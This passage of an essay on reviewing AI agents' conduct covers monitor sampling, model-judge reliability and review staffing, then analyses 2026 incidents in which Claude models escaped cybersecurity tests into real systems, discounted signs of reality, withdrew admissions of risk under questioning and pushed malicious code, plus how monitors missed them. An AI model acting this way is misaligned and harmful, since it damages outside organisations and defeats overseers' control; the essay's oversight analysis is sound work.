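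A developer can find more violations on the same budget by checking suspicious sessions more often. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged sessions fell just short of the monitor's threshold. People read 2,000 of these and find 40 violations, which suggests about 400 in the whole group. Engineers can study the 40 and lower the threshold. But this sample puts almost no limit on how many violations there might be in the other 975,000 unflagged sessions, which scored lower. Only a large random sample of those sessions can do that.

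### Whether measurement changes arbiters

Baseball umpires got 84.1% of calls right in 2008, when cameras began tracking pitches, and more than 92% in 2021, according to FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2*. Checks by the cameras may not explain all of the improvement, since other things also changed over those years.

The 2025 season gives a clearer example. The league graded umpires more strictly by shrinking the buffer around the strike zone's edge within which it forgave mistakes. Umpires responded by calling more balls. Most of the pitches they rule on (68% that year) are outside the zone, so an unsure umpire can raise his overall accuracy by leaning toward "ball". Accuracy on pitches outside the zone rose and overall accuracy set a record, but accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points, by far the largest drop in four years of decline.

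Umpires had improved the league's measure of their accuracy partly by calling some good strikes balls. Anyone who audits a monitor should therefore publish two error rates, one for violations it missed and one for innocent sessions it flagged. Nearly all sessions are innocent, so a monitor that flagged fewer sessions could have a better combined error rate even if it missed more violations.

Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers (2010), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, tested for racial bias in more than a decade of US professional basketball games without knowing which individual fouls the referees had called wrongly. The league assigned its three-person crews without regard to race, so they could compare the same players' fouls under different crews. Players received up to 4% fewer fouls when the referees were of their own race than when the referees were of the other race. The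 league rejected the finding, citing its own analysis of individual calls.

The New York Times put an early version of the study on its front page in May 2007. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), Price, Wolfers and Devin Pope found that the bias had continued in the seasons between the end of the original data and the news coverage. They found no sign of it in the seasons after the coverage. League officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed the referees' training or incentives because of it, so the economists concluded that the referees had probably corrected the bias themselves once they learned of it.

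That is encouraging, but it may have another explanation. Two months after the newspaper story, the public learned that the referee Tim Donaghy had bet on games, and the whole profession came under scrutiny. That scrutiny may have made referees more careful, although it is harder to see why general caution would remove a racial difference in particular.

Like the research on asylum judges, this method relies on how cases reach the arbiters and does not require knowing the right answer to each one. Bias is even easier to detect in a model judge, because the auditor can submit the same transcript twice, attributing it once to the judge's own developer and once to a rival. Any consistent difference in its rulings must come from the label.

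However, publicity alone can't improve a model judge. Someone has to rewrite its prompt, retrain it or replace it, and a replacement isn't always better.

### Replacing a model judge

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested what happens when an evaluator upgrades its judge to a larger model or a newer release. The judges were four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They ruled on four sets of cases that people had already decided. In three sets, they chose the better of two responses, and in the fourth they graded technical answers on a three-level scale.

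To test an upgrade, the researchers looked at cases where the old and new judges disagreed. Suppose they disagree on 48 of 400 cases, and the new judge is right in 30 of those and the old judge in the other 18. The new judge's accuracy is then three percentage points higher. But two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the improvement might not be real.

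Yang and colleagues made 18 such comparisons between neighboring models. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one apparent difference among that many, so they set a stricter threshold. Only two comparisons passed it, both for the step from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky cases, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases passed even the ordinary threshold.

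The benefit of a larger model also depended on the cases.

| Cases | Smallest Qwen | Largest Qwen | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (tricky pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena (general preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

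On the last two sets, a model about 19 times as large did no better than the smallest one, and the small declines could be due to chance. No judge was best at everything, so a developer that picks its judge from a general ranking may get a poor one for its own cases. These are fairly small models from two families, and upgrades among the strongest models may give different results, but a developer would have to test that.

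Replacing the judge also makes earlier results hard to compare with later ones. Suppose a developer's old judge found violations in 4% of an agent's sessions last spring, and its new judge finds them in 2% this fall. The agent may have improved, or the new judge may be more lenient. The developer can check by running both judges on the same sessions for a while. If the old judge still finds violations in 4% of the fall sessions, the agent probably hasn't changed.

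Some of the largest effects in the study may have come from the software that recorded the judges' verdicts. When the smallest Qwen model debated LLMBar cases with a much stronger model, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded answer "A", and it kept no log of how often this happened. Part of the rise could have come from the software reading more verdicts in later rounds. Yang and colleagues therefore don't attribute the rise to the discussion, and they propose a list of what anyone using model judges should report.

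| What to report | Mistake it helps readers avoid |
|---|---|
| The number of valid cases, the number of readable verdicts, and the treatment of ties | Comparing two judges on different sets of cases |
| How often the software could read a verdict, and what it did otherwise | Taking a software fault for a change in accuracy |
| Results with the answers in reverse order, and with padding added | Trusting a ranking that depends on order or length |
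| The correlation between judges' errors, as well as the number of judges | Overestimating what extra votes add |
| For debates, the raw text and the verdict from every round | Crediting discussion with an effect that had another cause |
| Tests on the same cases, adjusted for the number of comparisons, with margins of error | Announcing an improvement that could be chance |

For rulings on conduct, the list should also include separate rates for missed violations and false alarms. Most of the study's cases were about which of two answers was better, so this distinction didn't arise.

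### Planted, repeated and reversed cases

An auditor can test a judge by planting cases with known answers among the ordinary ones. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted violations, and people confirm 40 real ones among the sessions it flagged, there were probably about 50 real violations in total. This estimate assumes that the planted violations are as hard to spot as the real ones. Engineers tend to invent obvious violations, which would make the monitor look better than it is. Real incidents that are new to the monitor, with the names changed, make better test cases.

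Repeating a case shows whether a judge is consistent, which is necessary but far from sufficient. When Yang and colleagues had the smallest Qwen model vote several times on each LLMBar case, its votes were nearly always the same, yet it was wrong more often than right. Taking the majority of five votes raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

The standard test for a judge that compares two answers is to show it the pair in both orders. A sound judge should prefer the same answer both times. The smallest Qwen model changed its verdict on 32.0% of LLMBar cases. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest of the four MiniMax releases, did so on 14.7%, the highest rate among them. Padding an answer with harmless filler also swayed all the judges, but it affected the weaker ones more.

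Another advantage of the reversal test is that it needs no answer key. If one answer is better and the judge picks a different answer in each order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that flips on 14.7% of cases is therefore wrong in at least 7.35% of its verdicts, averaged over both orders. The true rate will be higher, because the judge can also prefer the worse answer both times.

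When a monitor reads a single transcript, the auditor can't swap the order of two answers, but can vary other details that shouldn't affect the ruling, such as whether the complaint comes before or after the developer's reply, or the order of the criteria. If the ruling changes, it is weak evidence about the agent's conduct.

### When the experts disagree

Audits need someone to decide the right answer, and experts may disagree on subjective questions. To see how much this limited their results, Yang and colleagues used kappa to measure how closely each human annotator agreed with the others. On PandaLM, the annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.920, while the best model judge reached only 0.753 and so had room to improve. On the technical answers, the annotators reached only 0.562, and the best judge scored 0.620. These labels are too noisy to show whether a judge has improved beyond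 that level, so the judge's higher score doesn't mean it is better than the experts.

A sensible auditor would have several experts rule separately, then treat the clear and the disputed cases differently. Suppose three experts review 300 of a monitor's rulings. They agree with each other on 240, and the monitor disagrees with them on 12 of those, or 5%. The auditor should count those 12 as errors. On the other 60, the experts split two to one, and the monitor sides with the minority in 21. An expert picked at random would on average have been in the minority in 20, so the monitor did about as well as one of the experts. This comparison slightly favors the experts, because each one's vote helps form the majority. The auditor would still want to check whether the 21 all lean the same way, for example toward clearing the agent.

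The website Umpire Scorecards used to handle disputed cases in a similar way. Before 2026, the exact edge of the strike zone was partly up to the umpire, so the site counted a call as wrong only when it was almost certainly wrong. Once the league set an exact zone for challenges, the site dropped that tolerance. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) estimates that dropping the tolerance alone adds about 1.5 errors per 100 calls, and that grading older calls by the new zone would add another 0.5. An umpire could therefore make the same calls before and after the change and appear to have become worse.

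An auditor of AI conduct could avoid this confusion by publishing both figures. In the example, the monitor has 12 errors out of 300 (4%) if only unanimous cases count, and 33 (11%) if every ruling that differs from the majority counts. The other 21 rulings should go to the people who wrote the criteria, who may be able to settle some of them by clarifying the wording.

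## A complete procedure for reviewing an AI agent's conduct

Suppose a developer's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a week, and the developer wants to rule on their conduct using all the steps described so far. The figures here are illustrative.

Monitoring software reads every session and flags 5,000 of them. Three model judges rule separately on each flagged session. They agree on 4,000, and those rulings stand unless someone objects. One person spends 20 minutes on each of the other 1,000. Users, outside monitors and others contest 200 of the 5,000 rulings, and three people hear each contested case for 45 minutes. Auditors then spend 20 minutes on each of 400 random rulings and 400 random sessions that the software did not flag.

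| Work | Cases a week | People's time per case | Hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that split the model judges | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 333 | 32% |
| Contested rulings | 200 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 450 | 43% |
| Audits | 800 | 20 minutes | 267 | 25% |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,050 | 100% |

At 40 hours a week, this is work for about 26 full-time reviewers. Reviewers also need time for training, meetings and holidays, so if each spends 30 hours a week on cases, the developer needs 35. Reading all million sessions for 20 minutes each would take more than 8,300 people, even if each spent 40 hours a week on cases.

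The weak point is the 4,000 rulings that no person sees. In Kohli's tests, when all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. At that rate, about 364 of the 4,000 rulings would be wrong every week. The real figure could be much higher or lower, since Kohli used older models and a different task. The audit is meant to measure it. Sending possible serious breaches to a person even when the judges agree would add 33 hours for every 100 cases.

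### Which number moves the cost most

The next table doubles one number at a time. It assumes that the judges still split on a fifth of flagged sessions and that people contest 4% of rulings, except where a row doubles one of those rates.

| Change | Hours a week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,050 | 26 |
| Twice as many flags | 1,833 | 46 |
| Twice as many contested rulings | 1,500 | 38 |
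| Twice as many cases that split the judges | 1,383 | 35 |
| Twice as many audits | 1,317 | 33 |

The number of flags matters most because each flag can lead to a review and then to a hearing. That number depends heavily on how the developer sets up the software. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet, the first scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. At that rate, the developer in the example would have about 19,000 flags a week and need 82 reviewers. Anthropic deliberately made that scan broad and had Claude read the flagged transcripts, so people saw far fewer.

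Raising the software's threshold is therefore the easiest way to save money, but also the most dangerous. Sessions that no longer trigger a flag join the 995,000 unflagged ones, of which people read only the 400 in the audit. Even if those 400 contain no violations, the rest could contain thousands.

A safer way to save time is to start each hearing with two people, who rule separately, and add the third only if they disagree. When the first two agree, a third vote can't change the majority, so every case has the same outcome as before. If they disagree in 30% of the 200 cases, hearings take 345 hours instead of 450. The developer loses only the occasional dissent, which might have pointed to an unclear passage in the criteria.

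The example leaves out complaints about sessions that the software never flagged. If one in 1,000 of those sessions led to a complaint, and each complaint got a full hearing, the reviewers would have another 2,240 hours of work a week. One person should screen each complaint first, which would take about 330 hours a week in total.

Some weeks will bring more flags than the staff can handle, and reviewers under pressure may start dismissing them. Anthropic had this problem with its training tasks in 2026. By its own account, in April it froze changes to those tasks for about a month, flagged over 10% of those in use, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them. A developer could adopt a similar rule for agents, such as stopping the riskiest type of session whenever the backlog exceeds a week's work. That would be expensive, but it would give the product team a reason to care about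 the backlog.

The reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", because the overseers can become scapegoats for failures they could not have stopped. They applied their framework to a hiring system and found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A panel of three has the same weakness, so one member should write and sign the reasons for each ruling.

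### The 2026 incidents: criteria and arbiters

The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how these steps work in practice. In each, a configuration error let Claude models enter real outside systems during a cybersecurity test, although the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned, mainly because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

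No routine check caught the incidents. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had broken out of a test, which prompted Anthropic to start searching its records two days later. It found three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

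The criteria were partly in place beforehand. Anthropic found biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It had described milder forms of both in reports on earlier models, but it had not tracked biased reasoning closely or published a threshold for either fault. The arbiters in effect set the threshold after they had seen the conduct.

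This is hard to avoid in the first case of its kind. Anthropic partly made up for it by testing other models for the same fault. It ran models going back to Claude 4 through 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and had a model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Those scores could help set a threshold for the next case.

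Anthropic staff made both rulings, the lenient one in July and the stricter one in September. The second somewhat embarrassed the company, which is a reason to take it seriously. But Anthropic had built the models, commissioned the tests and written the prompts, so it was also judging its own conduct. Under this procedure, staff could have made a provisional ruling, and outside arbiters would have made the final one.

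### The record and the right to object

Anthropic's staff could see all the transcripts. The company published one, from the Mythos 5 incident, with light redactions, but withheld the others to protect the affected organizations. Outsiders can therefore check the most serious finding but have to trust Anthropic on the other findings, unless METR confirms them.

Anthropic's agreement with METR allows an initial eight weeks for that investigation. METR had been asking for something like this; The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth. Access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to another METR assessment showed. Anthropic doesn't always use such powers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section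 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026)evaluated its August risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

A judge's ruling can depend on what the judge sees. The Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Seeing the reasoning helped in the incident involving an unreleased research model, which the monitor caught only because the model eventually noticed the harm and mentioned it in its reasoning. A developer should therefore run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and flag a session if either version raises an alarm. This would produce more flags and require more reviewers.

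Anthropic notified the affected organizations, which gave them a chance to complain, but they had no formal right to contest its ruling before an independent arbiter. Irregular, the company that built the test environments, began its own investigation.

An agent's failed attempt to quit a task should immediately alert a person. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, realized the task was impossible and used a command to abandon it, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, then carried on and broke into a real system.

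### The case for and against the ruling

The models behaved differently, so the ruling is stronger against some than others.

| Model | Evidence against it | Evidence in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Its reasoning clearly treated signs of the real internet as real after only 1% of its actions | It dropped its original route once a message stated outright that the target was live |
| Internal research model | It read 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy read 66% that way | It tested whether the internet was real, and stopped after recognizing a real company |
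| Opus 4.7 | It knew the company was real, but questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns | It stopped when an added note prohibited access |
| Early Opus 4.6 | It never questioned whether it had permission | It tried eight times to quit |

The best argument for the ruling is that other models behaved differently in the same situation. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 transcript from the moment the model committed to its harmful plan. Mythos 5 held back from the next step in about 23% of reruns, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back every time. All three models had the same misleading prompt and the same history, so the faulty setup can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did.

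Mythos 5's answers under questioning also count against it. When it admitted that its actions might cause real harm, Anthropic's researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted there was no risk in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

The best argument against the ruling is that people created the conditions for the harm. They told the models that the environment was simulated, asked them to break into something, and set no limits on which systems they could attack. Anthropic's July report called the models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) also treats the episode as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than as four model failures. One outside partner had built all four test environments.

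Anthropic's experiments give this view some support. The research model looked for other targets after the software shut down the machine it was supposed to attack. When researchers changed the instructions to let it quit a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of the shutdown. Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified reruns, but in none of the reruns that included a note prohibiting access. A few sentences in the prompts might have prevented much of the harm.

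The evidence has other weaknesses. Anthropic relied heavily on models to classify the results and could not check them all by hand. Its readings of the models' internal activity gave only weak support, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Replays can also count against a model as well as for it. The research model deserves some credit for stopping on its own, but it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of Anthropic's replays of that moment. Opus 5 nearly always went ahead when replayed from an earlier decision point in the same transcript, so its good record in the Mythos 5 comparison doesn't carry over to every situation.

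On balance, the ruling against Mythos 5 is convincing, because other models did better with the same information. The finding that Opus 4.7 was reckless is also reasonable, because a model that recognizes it has reached a real company should check whether it has permission. The case against the early Opus 4.6 is less settled, and Anthropic calls its assessment of that incident preliminary.

The two arguments are also compatible, because a badly designed test can expose a real fault in a model. Anthropic accepts that this case involved both. A better ruling would make separate findings about each model, the company that wrote the prompts and the partner that built the environments, since each needs a different remedy.

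### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic briefly paused its cybersecurity tests and added a live monitor that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable, because models given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it.

Prompts should now also specify which targets and actions the exercise allows, and give boundaries as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model may take it as evidence that whatever it reaches must be fake.

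An AI agent can become less likely to follow even a clear instruction during a long task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and that step. Developers may need to repeat important limits throughout a session.

Anthropic also found a mistake in how it had trained Mythos 5. It had made two versions, one with some early training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within normal variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks removing the tasks probably contributed to the model's misconduct. Its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this serious, and it has since added test scenarios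 based on the incidents.

### How each step fails

The table lists the main choice at each step, what usually goes wrong, and a sign that would reveal the failure.

| Step | Choice to make | Usual failure | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What to settle in advance and what to leave to judgment | The text has a gap or allows two readings | Judges with the same record cite different passages |
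| Arbiters | Who appoints, pays and can remove them | An arbiter has a stake in the answer | Arbiters without that stake rule differently on the same cases |
| Record | What the developer must keep and hand over | The arbiter sees a selective or persuasive account | The ruling changes when someone removes the model's reasoning |
| First ruling | Which cases models may decide alone | The judges share a mistake | People overturn many unanimous rulings in a random audit |
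| Human review | How many cases each person gets | Reviewers accept drafts or dismiss flags to keep up | Time per case falls as the backlog grows |
| Objection | Who receives notice, and how long they have | Affected people never learn of the ruling | Audits find many errors, but few people object |
| Appeal | How far to defer to the first ruling | The appeal repeats the original process | Reviewers uphold planted rulings that are clearly wrong |
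| Enforcement | What must change, and by when | The developer accepts the ruling but changes nothing | The same violation recurs after the deadline |
| Training | Which rulings to use as rewards | The model learns to please the judge | The training judge's approval rises while a separate judge's falls |
| Audit | How many cases to check, and how to pick them | Auditors check only flagged sessions | Outsiders report serious incidents that the software never flagged |

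These signs help the developer decide where to look next, but none is conclusive. For example, time per case may fall because reviewers have become more skilled, and few people may object because the rulings are good.

### Cases that do not suit the procedure

Reviewing conduct afterward is a poor way to deal with irreversible harm, because even a perfect ruling comes too late to prevent it. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident only about seven months after it happened.

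The developer has to prevent such actions, and automatic blocking alone is not enough. Anthropic tested a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they run, and estimated it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Gaube and colleagues add that live human oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, so developers may have to build limits into such systems before using them.

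The procedure also breaks down when no available judge understands the conduct. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, came close to this. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI ran the test and published its own report alongside Anthropic's, so the public had two independent readings of the incident.

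The two organizations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could still be dangerous in use. Having more judges read the same transcripts would not settle the question, since the conduct could look the same either way.

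If judges do little better than chance on test cases of some type, the developer should record conduct of that type as "not established" and limit the agent to work that people can check. Judges may do this poorly more often as agents improve. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI lose practice at the work, and so lose the expertise they need to oversee the AI.

Finally, the procedure can't settle public disagreement about the criteria themselves. Suppose an agent doing a company's accounts finds signs of tax fraud, and its specification tells it to raise the matter with the client but not to contact the authorities. Every judge might agree that the agent followed the specification. Someone who thinks it should have reported the fraud would still object, and an appeal could only confirm that the arbiters had read the specification correctly.

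The cybersecurity tests raise a similar question, because internet access makes a test more realistic but puts outsiders at risk who never agreed to take part. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against that risk. A review panel can decide whether a test stayed within its limits, but it has no special authority to decide how much risk outsiders should bear. It should record complaints about the level of risk separately and pass them to lawmakers or another body that answers to the public.
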